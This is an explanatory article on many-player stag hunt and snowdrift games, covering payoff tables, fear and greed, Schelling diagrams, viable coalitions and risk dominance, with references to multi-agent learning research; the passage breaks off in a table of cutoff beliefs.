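# Stag hunt and snowdrift games with many players: Schelling diagrams and cooperation among learning agents

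## Two-player games and the reasons to defect

The stag hunt and the snowdrift game are models of cooperation from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In both games, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. In the stag hunt, a player does best by cooperating, but only if the player's partners cooperate too. In the snowdrift game, a player does best by doing the opposite of what the others do. Philosophers have used the stag hunt as a simple model of the social contract, and biologists have used the snowdrift game to explain why some microbes live off what others produce. Computer scientists now use both games to study artificial agents.

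The Schelling diagram, which the economist Thomas Schelling introduced in 1973, is a common way to draw a stag hunt or snowdrift game with more than two players. It shows what one player earns by cooperating and by defecting for each number of cooperators among the others. Most of the ideas needed to read the diagram already appear in the two-player games.

### A hunt and a snowdrift

Jean-Jacques Rousseau told the story of the hunt in passing in his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), while imagining how early humans might have begun to work together. When a group hunts a deer, each hunter knows he must stay at his post. But if a hare runs within reach of one of them, Rousseau has no doubt that the hunter will chase it and care little that his companions lose the deer.

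In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Skyrms (2001) pointed out that Rousseau does not tell us what a hare is worth compared with a share of the stag, whether the hunt succeeds if everyone stays put, or whether two hunters might chase the same hare. Skyrms turned the story into a game by assuming that a hare hunter does equally well whatever the others do, and that a lone stag hunter catches nothing. In his two-player version, a hare is worth 3, a share of the stag 4, and hunting stag alone 0.

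Skyrms found the same structure in David Hume. Two men in a boat reach their destination if both row, but if only one rows, he wastes his effort. Hume also wrote that two neighbours can manage to drain a meadow because each sees that the project will fail if he does not do his part. A thousand people, he thought, could hardly agree on such a project.

The snowdrift game is more recent, and Hauert, in *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*, cites the economist Robert Sugden's 1986 work for it. Two drivers are caught in a blizzard on either side of a snowdrift. Each can get out and shovel or stay in the warm car. If both shovel, they share the work and get home. If only one shovels, both still get home, but that driver does all the work. If neither shovels, both stay stuck until the snow melts.

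### Payoffs and equilibria

If the players are interchangeable, a two-player game of this kind can be described by four payoffs. R (for "reward") is what each player earns when both cooperate, and P ("punishment") is what each earns when both defect. When only one cooperates, the cooperator earns S ("sucker") and the defector earns T ("temptation"). Hunting stag and shovelling snow count as cooperation. Skyrms's stag hunt has R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 3.

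*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives standard payoffs for three games, including Chicken, also called the snowdrift game.

| Game | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken (snowdrift) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story of two suspects who can each keep silent or inform on the other. Hauert describes the game more plainly, as one in which each player can give up something to provide the other with a larger benefit. The payoffs in the table match this description if both players start with 1, and helping takes 1 from the helper and gives 3 to the other player.

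A player's *best response* is the choice that earns them the most, given what the others do. In a two-player game, a player finds it by comparing R with T if the other cooperates, and S with P if the other defects. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no player gains by changing alone. The equilibrium is pure if nobody randomises.

In chicken, the best response to a cooperator is to defect, which earns 4 instead of 3, and the best response to a defector is to cooperate, which earns 1 instead of 0. Neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium, because either player could gain by switching. The other two outcomes, in which one player cooperates and the other defects, are equilibria. The cooperator earns only 1 to the defector's 4, but would get 0 by defecting too. Each player would prefer to be the defector,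 and the game doesn't determine which one will be.

In the stag hunt, a player whose partner cooperates earns 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the partner defects, the player earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The best response is to match the partner, so the pure equilibria are mutual cooperation, worth 4 to each player, and mutual defection, worth 1 to each. Both players prefer mutual cooperation, but a player who switches alone from either equilibrium earns less.

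These numbers differ from Skyrms's only in that a hare hunter earns 3 if the other player hunts stag but 1 if both hunt hare. Skyrms allowed for this, since a lone hare hunter has no competition, and still called the game a stag hunt as long as the effect was small. A drop from 3 to 1 is not especially small, but the pure equilibria are the same.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection is therefore the best response to either action, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although each player would earn 3 instead of 1 if both cooperated.

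### Fear and greed

The comparisons also show two reasons a player might defect. The first is *fear*, which exists when P > S, so a player whose partner defects does better by defecting too. The second is *greed*, which exists when T > R, so a player whose partner cooperates does better by defecting. Both words describe payoffs, not emotions, so they also apply to computer programs.

The stag hunt has fear (1 > 0) but no greed (3 < 4). The snowdrift game has greed (4 > 3) but no fear (0 < 1), and the prisoner's dilemma has both. Leibo and colleagues use the differences P − S and T − R as the axes of a chart, with each of the three games in a different quarter. The remaining quarter holds games with neither motive, where cooperating is always the best response and there is no dilemma.

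Trust in the partner encourages cooperation in the stag hunt but not in the snowdrift game. A player who is certain that the partner will cooperate should hunt stag in the first game, but in the second should stay in the car and let the other driver shovel. Skyrms describes stag hunters as needing a measure of trust. With his numbers, even a player who thinks the partner equally likely to hunt stag or hare should hunt hare, which yields 3 against an average of 2 for stag. This makes hare hunting "risk dominant".

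Changing the circumstances can add or remove one of the motives to defect. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) gives the drivers a benefit b from getting home and a total labour cost c, so R = b − c/2, S = b − c, T = b and P = 0. With b = 4 and c = 2, the payoffs are R = 3, S = 2, T = 4 and P = 0, which is a snowdrift game with a slightly higher S than in the table. If a bigger drift raises c to 6, S falls to −2. Shovelling alone is then worse than leaving the road blocked, so fear as well as greed gives the drivers a reason to defect, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

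Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms gives an example with R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2, in which each round has a 0.6 chance of being followed by another. Players either always defect or play "trigger", cooperating until the other player defects and defecting from then on. The game lasts 2.5 rounds on average, so two trigger players, who get 3 per round, expect a total of 7.5 each. A constant defector who meets a trigger player gets 4 in the first round and 2 in every later round, for an expected total of 7. A trigger player who meets a constant defector expects 4, and two constant defectors expect 5 each.

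If we treat the strategies as single choices, the repeated game has R = 7.5, S = 4, T = 7 and P = 5, which makes it a stag hunt. The prospect of future rounds has removed the greed, since T is now less than R, but the fear remains, since P is still more than S. Skyrms observes that repetition here turns the prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust, so the problem of cooperation is not solved.

### Is the snowdrift game a dilemma?

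A *social dilemma* is, roughly, a situation in which individual and collective interests conflict. Leibo and colleagues define it precisely for two players. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (R > P) and better than cooperating with a defector (R > S). Fear, greed or both must be present. Finally, 2R must exceed T + S, so that two players who take turns exploiting each other do worse than two who always cooperate. All three games in the table meet this last condition (6 > 5 for chicken, 8 > 3 for the stag hunt, and 6 > 4 for the prisoner's dilemma).

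Doebeli and Hauert's version of the snowdrift game does not satisfy the strict inequality 2R > T + S. Both sides equal 2b − c, because clearing the road takes the same total work whether one driver does it or both do, and both get home either way. The original snowdrift story is therefore not a social dilemma under the strict inequality.

Doebeli and Hauert still call the snowdrift game a social dilemma, on different grounds. In their model, members of a large population meet at random and the more successful choice spreads. The share of cooperators settles at 1 − c/(2b − c), and the average payoff there is lower than it would be if everyone cooperated. With b = 4 and c = 2, two thirds of the drivers cooperate and the average payoff is about 2.67, against 3 under full cooperation. The loss comes entirely from the one meeting in nine in which both drivers stay in their cars. When only one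 driver shovels, the split may be unfair, but the pair's average payoff is still 3.

### One ordering, three stories

The snowdrift game is closely related to two older games, chicken and hawk–dove. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves they crash. In hawk–dove, two animals contest a resource, and each can either fight for it or merely make a display. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) defines all three games by the same payoff ordering, T > R > S > P, so they have the same best responses and pure equilibria.

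According to EvoLudo, Hauert's collection of online tutorials, behavioural ecologists mostly prefer the name hawk–dove, while economists and political scientists often use chicken, but neither name suggests cooperation. Swerving only avoids a disaster, whereas shovelling produces a benefit that the shoveller shares. Yeast cells are in a similar position to the shoveller when they secrete an enzyme that turns their surroundings into food. Making the enzyme takes resources, and nearby cells can feed without making any, but a cell with no producers around it is better off making its own.

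### Players that learn

So far the players have known their payoffs and worked out what to do. In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error instead. The program, or *agent*, observes its situation, acts and receives a number as its reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023), a policy gives a probability to each action in each situation. For a single round of the stag hunt, the policy is one number, the probability of hunting stag. In a game that lasts many steps, the policy also has to cover where to move and when to wait, so Leibo and colleagues treat cooperation as a property of the whole policy.

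Fear and greed affect such an agent through the rewards it happens to receive. With the numbers in the table, a learner in the stag hunt whose partner cooperates in one round out of ten averages 0.4 by cooperating and 1.2 by defecting, so it drifts towards defection. In chicken, these averages are reversed, so the learner drifts towards cooperation.

In practice the partner is usually learning too. The agents that Leibo and colleagues trained learn independently, each treating the other as part of its environment without reasoning about how the other learns. The environment therefore keeps changing for each agent, and an action that earned a high reward early in training may earn a low one later. Researchers often train or test agents in *self-play*, where every player uses the same algorithm. Good results in self-play don't show how an agent would do with a partner that learned differently.

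### The size of the table

The payoff table grows exponentially with the number of players. It needs a cell for every combination of choices, and each cell holds a payoff for every player. With two choices each, N players can produce 2^N combinations, so the table holds N·2^N numbers, which is 8 for two players, 64 for four and 10,240 for ten. Du and colleagues describe the same growth as an obstacle for learning algorithms that try to model everyone's actions jointly. For Hume's thousand neighbours and their meadow, the number of payoffs would have 305 digits. If the neighbours are alike and only the number who dig matters, nearly all of these payoffs are repeats, and a Schelling diagram plots only the distinct ones.

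## How a Schelling diagram describes a game with many players

### The hockey players' problem

In 1969, a blow from a hockey stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. *Newsweek* reported that players still would not choose individually to wear helmets. Some were vain, and many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he went without one because the other players did, and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one.

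Schelling (1973) began *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with this story. The paper is about either-or choices in which one person's choice affects other people, an effect that economists call an *externality*. Examples are whether to get vaccinated, keep a dog on a lead or shovel the pavement outside one's house.

The hockey player's remark fits two different situations. In the first, a player without a helmet has an advantage no matter how many opponents wear one, so everyone will want to take his helmet off again and the league has to keep enforcing its rule. In the second, wearing a helmet is awkward only while few players do, so once the league has got enough players to wear helmets, nobody will want to go back.

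Schelling's curves show the difference between such cases. He also used them to work out how many people must cooperate before they benefit from cooperating. He concluded that the prisoner's dilemma is less special with many players than with two, because many other arrangements of the curves also leave people at an equilibrium that all of them would like to escape.

### Two curves instead of a table

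Suppose that N players each choose to cooperate or defect. For any one player, let x be the number of *other* players who cooperate, from 0 to N − 1. Let C(x) be that player's payoff from cooperating and D(x) the payoff from defecting. A Schelling diagram plots both curves, with x on the horizontal axis and payoffs on the vertical axis. *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021) explains the diagram from the position of a newcomer to a group whose other members have already chosen. The two curves show the newcomer's payoff from each choice.

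In a four-player game, each player faces 2³ = 8 possible combinations of the others' choices. If only the number of cooperators matters, there are just four cases (0, 1, 2 or 3 others cooperating). Each case has one payoff for cooperating and one for defecting, which makes eight numbers. Since the players are alike, the same eight numbers apply to all of them. For N players, the diagram needs 2N numbers, while the full table needs N·2^N. For Hume's thousand neighbours, the diagram needs only 2,000.

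A two-player game has just four: C(0) = S, C(1) = R, D(0) = P and D(1) = T. The cooperation line therefore runs from S to R and the defection line from P to T. These are the games from the previous section, redrawn in this way:

| Game | C(0) to C(1) | D(0) to D(1) | Pays more at x = 0 | Pays more at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken (snowdrift) | 1 to 3 | 0 to 4 | Cooperating | Defecting |
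| Stag hunt | 0 to 4 | 1 to 3 | Defecting | Cooperating |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 to 3 | 1 to 4 | Defecting | Defecting |

The lines cross in chicken and the stag hunt, but in this prisoner's dilemma they are parallel, with the line for defection 1 higher throughout. Schelling sketched every symmetric two-player game as a pair of straight lines. Four payoffs can be ranked in 24 ways without ties, but each ranking becomes another if the names of the two choices are swapped, so he needed twelve sketches.

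### Gaps and slopes

The vertical gap between the curves is what a player gains or loses by cooperating instead of defecting. *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players* (Peña and Nöldeke, 2023) calls C(x) − D(x) the private gain. A player would rather cooperate where it is positive. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes the result as a pressure on the number of cooperators, upwards where the cooperation curve is higher and downwards where the defection curve is higher.

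We can picture this as an arrow at each value of x, pointing right for more cooperation and left for less. In chicken, the arrow at x = 0 points right and the arrow at x = 1 points left, so both point towards a mixture. In the stag hunt, these two arrows point the opposite way, towards the ends. In the prisoner's dilemma, both point left. Each arrow shows which switch would benefit one player if the others kept their choices. A real group may not follow the arrows because, as Schelling warned, the curves leave out the timing of choices, what people know about each other, bargaining and custom.

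The slopes of the curves show how one player's choice affects everyone else. If a player switches from defecting to cooperating, each of the others has one more cooperator around them and moves one step to the right on their own curve. When both curves rise, cooperation helps the others whether they cooperate or defect. All three games in the table have this property.

Peña and Nöldeke call an action cooperative if it meets two conditions. First, everyone does better when all choose it than when none do, so C(N−1) > D(0). Second, neither curve ever falls, and at least one rises somewhere. Skyrms's original stag hunt has a flat defection line because stag hunters don't help hare hunters, but it still qualifies because they help each other.

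Some either-or choices fail this test, such as Schelling's example of a choice between two congested roads. A driver who takes the second road relieves drivers on the first but slows those on the second, so one curve rises and the other falls. Schelling called this a *contingent* externality, because whether it helps or harms a person depends on what that person has chosen. Neither road is the cooperative choice, although drivers may still divide badly between them.

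### Fear, greed and equilibrium

With many players, fear and greed are comparisons of C and D at the two ends of the diagram. There is fear if D(0) > C(0), where nobody else cooperates, and greed if D(N−1) > C(N−1), where everybody else does.

Hughes and colleagues use these motives to define a social dilemma with any number of players. Each player must get a higher payoff from full cooperation than from full defection, C(N−1) > D(0), and than from cooperating alone, C(N−1) > C(0), and there must be fear, greed or both. Their definition omits the two-player condition 2R > T + S, so it includes Doebeli and Hauert's snowdrift game, which failed only that condition. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, use the same conditions as Hughes and colleagues for the games in which they test language models.

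Suppose that k of the N players cooperate. Each cooperator sees k − 1 others cooperating, and gains nothing by switching if C(k−1) ≥ D(k−1). Each defector sees k others cooperating, and gains nothing by switching if D(k) ≥ C(k). The state is a pure Nash equilibrium if both conditions hold. When k = 0 there are no cooperators, so the only condition is D(0) ≥ C(0). When k = N there are no defectors, so the only condition is C(N−1) ≥ D(N−1).

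For two players, this test gives the equilibria already found, with k = 1 in chicken and k = 0 or k = 2 in the stag hunt. It gives the number of cooperators but doesn't identify them. Chicken has two equilibria with k = 1, one for each driver who might swerve. In a larger group, for any k that passes the test, each possible set of k cooperators gives a separate equilibrium.

With more than two players, the curves can also change between their ends in ways that fear and greed don't capture. One of Schelling's examples is a committee meeting, which a member has reason to attend only if their presence would complete the quorum. Suppose that a committee has five members and a quorum of three, that a valid meeting gives every member a payoff of 3 whether present or not, and that attending lowers a member's payoff by 1.

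| Others who attend (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(x), attend | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D(x), stay away | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

This game has both fear (0 > −1) and greed (3 > 2), like the prisoner's dilemma. But a member who expects exactly two others to attend should also attend, because a third person makes the quorum. It is an equilibrium for nobody to attend, and also for exactly three to attend, since those three do better by attending (C(2) = 2 > D(2) = 0) and the rest do better by staying away (D(3) = 3 > C(3) = 2). There are ten equilibria of the second kind, one for each possible group of three, and comparing the curves only at their ends would not reveal them.

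### A public-goods game

Economists often study cooperation with a public-goods game, in which players pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. Suppose four players can each contribute 4 or nothing, and a banker doubles the pot and divides it equally among them. Each contribution of 4 becomes 8, so every player, including the contributor, receives 2 from it.

A player who keeps their money while x others contribute earns D(x) = 2x. A player who contributes adds another 2 to everyone's share but pays 4, and so earns C(x) = 2(x + 1) − 4 = 2x − 2.

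| Others who contribute (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(x), contribute | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| D(x), keep the money | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The curves are parallel straight lines, and the defection curve is 2 higher throughout. There is fear at the left end and greed at the right, and every arrow points left. The game is a four-player prisoner's dilemma. In its only equilibrium nobody contributes and everyone earns 0, although everyone would earn 4 if all contributed.

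The slopes show why the outcome is wasteful. A player who switches to contributing loses 2 but moves each of the other three players one step to the right on the diagram, which raises each of their payoffs by 2. The group therefore gains 6 − 2 = 4 from each switch, no matter who switches or how many already contribute.

If the banker multiplies the pot by m, each unit contributed returns m/4 to its contributor and m to the group. Contributing costs the player money when m is less than 4 and benefits the group when m is more than 1, so the game is a dilemma when m is between 1 and 4. With N players, it is a dilemma when m is between 1 and N.

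*Coopshift* (2026), which tests language models, uses a three-player game in which the gap and the slope can be set separately. Everyone starts with 2 points, and a cooperator pays a cost c to give a benefit b to each of the other two. This makes C(x) = 2 − c + bx and D(x) = 2 + bx. The lines are parallel again, with a gap of c and a slope of b.

If c stays at 0.6 while b rises from 0.33 to 0.72, the private cost of cooperating doesn't change, but the payoff from full cooperation rises from 2.06 to 2.84. A purely selfish player would defect at either value of b, so any change in a model's behaviour would be a response to what cooperation does for others, or to what others might do in return.

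### How many cooperators are enough?

Schelling was especially interested in groups that might agree to cooperate while everyone else defects. The *minimum viable coalition* is the smallest such group whose members each earn more than they would if everyone defected. Its size is the smallest k for which C(k−1) > D(0). To find it on the diagram, we draw a horizontal line from the left end of the defection curve and find the first whole number x at which the cooperation curve is above the line. Because x is the number of other cooperators, the coalition has x + 1 members.

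In the public-goods game, each player earns D(0) = 0 when nobody contributes. A lone contributor loses 2, a pair breaks even, and three contributors earn C(2) = 2 each, so the minimum viable coalition is three. Du and colleagues observe that a dilemma with a larger minimum viable coalition generally takes more coordination to resolve.

A viable coalition need not be stable. Each of the three contributors earns 2, which is more than they would earn with no agreement, but any one of them could leave and earn D(2) = 4. Each would also prefer to trade places with the fourth player, who earns 6 without contributing.

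The minimum coalition size can grow with the population or stay the same, depending on how the benefits spread. With the banker's doubled pot, a coalition needs more than half of the players, so it takes three out of four or 51 out of 100. Schelling imagined shipowners sharing the cost of a lighthouse. If its value to each ship doesn't depend on how many others see it, the same number of paying owners is enough however many free riders there are. But in whaling, if enough ships hunt without limit, no number of whalers will be better off for restraining themselves.

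The number of players can change which game they are playing. Let C(x) = 2x − 3 and D(x) = x, so that the lines cross at x = 3. With two players, x is at most 1, and mutual cooperation pays −1, which is worse than the 0 from mutual defection. With three players, mutual cooperation pays 1, which is better than mutual defection, but defecting is still the better choice at every x, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With six players, x can reach 5, past the crossing, where cooperating pays 7 and defecting pays 5. Full cooperation and full defection are then both equilibria, as in a stag hunt.

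Schelling concluded that a many-player prisoner's dilemma may just be a game with two equilibria that has too few players to reach the better one. This holds only if the payoff curves keep their shape as players join, which they do for the lighthouse but not for the doubled pot.

### Counting the others or counting everyone

A diagram can instead have the total number of cooperators on its horizontal axis. A player's two options then lie diagonally, with cooperating one step to the right of defecting, because the player's own choice changes the total. When the axis shows only how many of the other players cooperate, the two options lie one above the other. Pretorius, Cameron and colleagues (2020) used the total in *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, and an anonymous NeurIPS reviewer asked them to reconsider. Another reviewer thought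 the paper had marked one of its equilibria wrongly.

Plotting payoffs against the total number of contributors can be misleading, as a change to the public-goods game shows. Suppose that the banker multiplies the pot by 5 instead of 2. Each contribution of 4 now returns 5 to the person who makes it, so C(x) = 5x + 1 and D(x) = 5x. Contributing earns a player 1 more whatever the others do, so there is no dilemma. But within any mixed group, defectors earn 4 more than contributors because they haven't paid the 4. When two players contribute, for example, they earn 6 each and the other two earn 10 each. If the axis counts every contributor, including the player whose payoff is plotted, the defection curve is 4 higher wherever both choices are present. A reader who compares the curves vertically will wrongly conclude that defecting is better. In the example, a contributor who switched to defecting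 would earn 5 instead of 6.

Formal definitions can cause the same confusion. Hughes and colleagues write R_c(ℓ) and R_d(ℓ) for the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors when ℓ players cooperate in total. Their diagram correctly pairs R_c(ℓ+1) with R_d(ℓ), which are C(x) and D(x). But they define greed as R_d(i) > R_c(i) for large enough i. If i is the total number of cooperators, the two-player stag hunt has greed, because when one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the hare hunter earns 3 and the stag hunter earns 0. Hughes and colleagues attribute only fear to the stag hunt, so i must be the number of other players who cooperate.

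The NeurIPS reviewer added that both axes are correct in principle and that Schelling had said so. Schelling's paper is inconsistent about which one it uses. He says his axis will count the others, for convenience, but the line he draws for the group's average payoff is exact only if the axis counts everyone. The difference of one person hardly matters in a large population, but in a group of four it can move an equilibrium or a viable coalition by a quarter of the group. Carling (1987), in *The Schelling Diagram*, complained that Schelling's later book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* was also ambiguous between two kinds of diagram that look alike but differ in meaning.

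### When numbers are not enough

The diagram rests on three assumptions: there are two choices, the players are identical, and only the number who make each choice matters. Schelling could relax the first assumption in some cases. When drivers choose among three or more roads, each driver slows down only those on the same road, and much the same analysis applies. The analysis doesn't carry over to choices that affect everyone, such as contributing to a pot.

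Unequal players are a bigger difficulty. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) calls a social dilemma asymmetric if any of the payoffs R, S, T and P differs between players. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) analyses a public-goods game in which players can contribute different amounts, and these amounts can have different multipliers. Suppose four players can contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively, and the banker doubles each contribution as before. If the first player keeps the 1 and exactly one other player contributes, the first player earns 1, 1.5 or 2, depending on who contributed. D(1) therefore has three values, so D cannot be drawn as a single curve.

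Some of the analysis still holds. In this game, a player with contribution a and multiplier r loses a(1 − r/N) by contributing, whatever the others do. With r = 2 and N = 4, everyone loses half of what they put in, so everyone should still defect. But if the multiplier for the largest contribution rises to 5, that player gains 1 by contributing while the other three still lose, and a single pair of curves for all players cannot show both incentives.

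Schelling had a partial solution for players who differ in how readily they cooperate. For each number of cooperators, we count how many people would want to cooperate if they saw that many. Suppose one of five hockey players will wear a helmet regardless, and the others will wear one once they see one, two, three and four helmets respectively. The first player's helmet leads the second to wear one, and so on until all five do. If the first player also waits to see another helmet, the team can go without helmets indefinitely, although all five wearing one would still be an equilibrium. This count shows where a group may settle, but no longer how much anyone earns.

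A Schelling diagram can fail even for identical players if it matters who is next to whom. Schelling described people sitting in a circle, each with a 60-watt lamp. Everyone needs 100 watts to read. A neighbour's lamp is worth half as much as one's own, and lamps farther away don't help. A reader with both neighbours' lamps on gets 60 + 30 + 30 = 120 watts, but with only one of them on gets 90. Two other lamps are therefore enough only if they belong to the reader's neighbours. If the same people sit in a line, the two at the ends can't read, so they switch off their lamps. Then their neighbours can't read either, and this continues until every lamp is off.

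*Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) studies dilemmas in which each agent can help only the next agent in a circle. Agents in the test game collect coins of different colours. An agent gains 2 when any agent picks up a coin of its colour, and loses 1 when it picks up a coin of another agent's colour.

A simplified version has four players in a ring, each of whom can give up 1 unit of payoff to give the next player 2. Averaging over which players cooperate gives a diagram with C(x) = 2x/3 − 1 and D(x) = 2x/3. It looks like an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a minimum viable coalition of three, since C(2) = 1/3. But that 1/3 is an average over unequal payoffs. When three players cooperate, the one after the defector loses 1, while the other two cooperators gain 1 each. The smallest coalition that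 benefits all its members is the whole ring.

The averages also don't show who could reward or punish whom. In a two-player game, a player can respond in kind to help or defection. In the ring, a player who receives help can't help the giver in return, so Le Gléau and colleagues had to design a strategy that tracks who helps whom across the whole network.

Du and colleagues cite *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis and colleagues, 2023) as an attempt to define social dilemmas without assuming symmetry. Its method lets each player pass fixed shares of its reward to particular others, and searches for the arrangement that makes cooperation everyone's best choice while letting the players keep as much as possible. In the four-player ring, a player gains exactly as much as it loses by helping if every player passes a third of its reward to the player who can help it.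 If the players had to divide their transfers equally among the other three, each would have to give away 60 percent of its reward to reach the same point.

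## Risk and reward in the many-player stag hunt

A stag hunt has two pure equilibria, and each hunter does best by matching what the others choose. But if everyone chooses at once, a hunter can only guess what the others will do. Whether hunting stag is worth the risk depends on that guess and on the payoffs, and a hunter in a group of ten may need to be far more confident that the others will hunt stag than a hunter in a pair would.

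*Equilibrium selection* is the task of singling out one equilibrium. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for it in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). Payoff dominance depends only on what players earn at each equilibrium, while risk dominance also depends on what they lose if they guess wrong about what others will do.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

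An equilibrium is *payoff dominant* if it gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. Some papers call this reward dominance. In the two-player stag hunt, mutual cooperation is payoff dominant because R > P.

To define risk dominance, suppose a player thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability p. Hunting stag then earns pR + (1 − p)S on average, and hunting hare earns pT + (1 − p)P. The two are equal at the *cutoff belief*:

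p* = (P − S) / (R − T + P − S)

Here P − S is what a player loses by hunting stag alone, and R − T is what a player loses by chasing a hare while the partner hunts stag. A player should hunt stag if their belief that the partner will hunt stag is above p*, and hare if it is below. Stag is *risk dominant* if it is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to hunt stag or hare. This is true when p* is below one half, or equivalently when R − T > P − S.

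In Skyrms's version of the game, where hare is risk dominant, the cutoff p* is 3/4. With the standard payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 1, both losses are 1, so p* is 1/2 and neither action is risk dominant. Risk dominance therefore can't be used to predict which action players will choose in the standard game.

When the two criteria disagree, Harsanyi and Selten's theory gives priority to payoff dominance, although Harsanyi reversed this priority in 1995. A common argument for payoff dominance is that players who could talk would persuade each other to hunt stag, and since they all know this, they can reach the same conclusion without talking. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) reply that this comes close to assuming that the group is rational as a whole, when the theory is supposed to start from individuals.

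Van Damme and Carlsson also offer a bet as a counterexample. You win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet, but lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both accepting is payoff dominant, but p* is 0.9. They believe many people would hesitate even if the two players could talk first.

### Four hunters and one stag

Suppose four hunters choose once, at the same time, between stag and hare. At least two must hunt the stag to catch it, and the stag hunters split its value of 10 equally. A hare is worth 1, and there are enough hares for everyone.

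| Others who hunt stag (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(x), hunt stag | 0 | 5 | 3.33 | 2.5 |
| D(x), hunt hare | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The game has two pure equilibria, all four players hunting hare and all four hunting stag. One stag hunter is not an equilibrium, because that player would do better hunting hare. Nor are two or three, because anyone still hunting hare would gain by switching to stag. Each player earns 2.5 when all hunt stag and 1 when all hunt hare, so the all-stag equilibrium is payoff dominant.

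The stag curve rises at first and then falls, because a third hunter adds nothing to the catch and takes a share from the other two. Hunting stag therefore fails Peña and Nöldeke's test for a cooperative action, which requires that neither curve ever fall. The group earns most when only two players hunt the stag. The game still meets Hughes and colleagues' conditions for a social dilemma, with fear but no greed.

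To find the cutoff belief, suppose that each of the other three hunts stag with probability p, independently of the rest. The chance that exactly one does is 3p(1 − p)², the chance that exactly two do is 3p²(1 − p), and the chance that all three do is p³. Multiplying these by the payoffs of 5, 3.33 and 2.5 and adding them up gives an average payoff from stag of:

15p − 20p² + 7.5p³

The average payoff from hunting stag equals 1, the value of a hare, when p is about 0.07. A hunter who thinks each of the others has a one in ten chance of hunting stag should therefore hunt stag, for an average of 1.31. The cutoff is low because any one of the three others can supply the help the hunter needs, and each half of a stag split two ways is worth five hares. At the cutoff, the chance that at least one of the three hunts stag is about one in five.

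### A safe action need not be risk dominant

Hunting hare is the *safe action* in this game, meaning the one with the highest guaranteed payoff. It always earns 1, while hunting stag can earn nothing.

The rewards in the example come from Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), who used them in *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* for a game where four agents move around a grid. They call hunting hare safe because its reward doesn't depend on the others, and they also call it risk dominant. But a safe choice isn't necessarily risk dominant, and with these rewards hare isn't. With two hunters, R = 5, S = 0 and T = P = 1, so p* is 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2. Stag is both payoff dominant and risk dominant, and would remain so until a hare was worth more than 2.5. With four hunters, p* is even lower.

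In the following three games, hare is always the safe action, but it is risk dominant in only one.

| Two-player game | R | S | T | P | p* | Risk-dominant action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyrms's stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | Hare |
| Standard stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | Neither |
| Rewards used by Huang and colleagues | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | Stag |

The safe action depends only on the worst payoff from each choice, while risk dominance depends on all four payoffs. If the stag were worth 1,000 instead of 10, hare would still be the safe action, but each of two hunters would need only a 0.2 percent chance that the other would help to make stag the better bet.

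This calculation applies to a single choice with the stated rewards. On the grid, agents have to reach their prey before time runs out, so the measured payoffs may differ. If two agents who both went after the stag caught it less than 40 percent of the time, while hares were still always caught, R would fall below 2 and hare would become risk dominant. That result would depend on how hard the stag is to catch and could not be inferred from the guaranteed reward for a hare alone.

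### When every hunter must take part

Now suppose that the stag escapes unless all N hunters take part, that each hunter earns 5 if they catch it, however large N is, and that a hare is still worth 1. If each of the others independently hunts stag with probability p, they all do so with probability p^(N−1). The cutoff belief solves 5p^(N−1) = 1, which gives p* = 0.2^(1/(N−1)).

| Hunters (N) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 1,000 |
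|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p* if all must hunt | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.998 |

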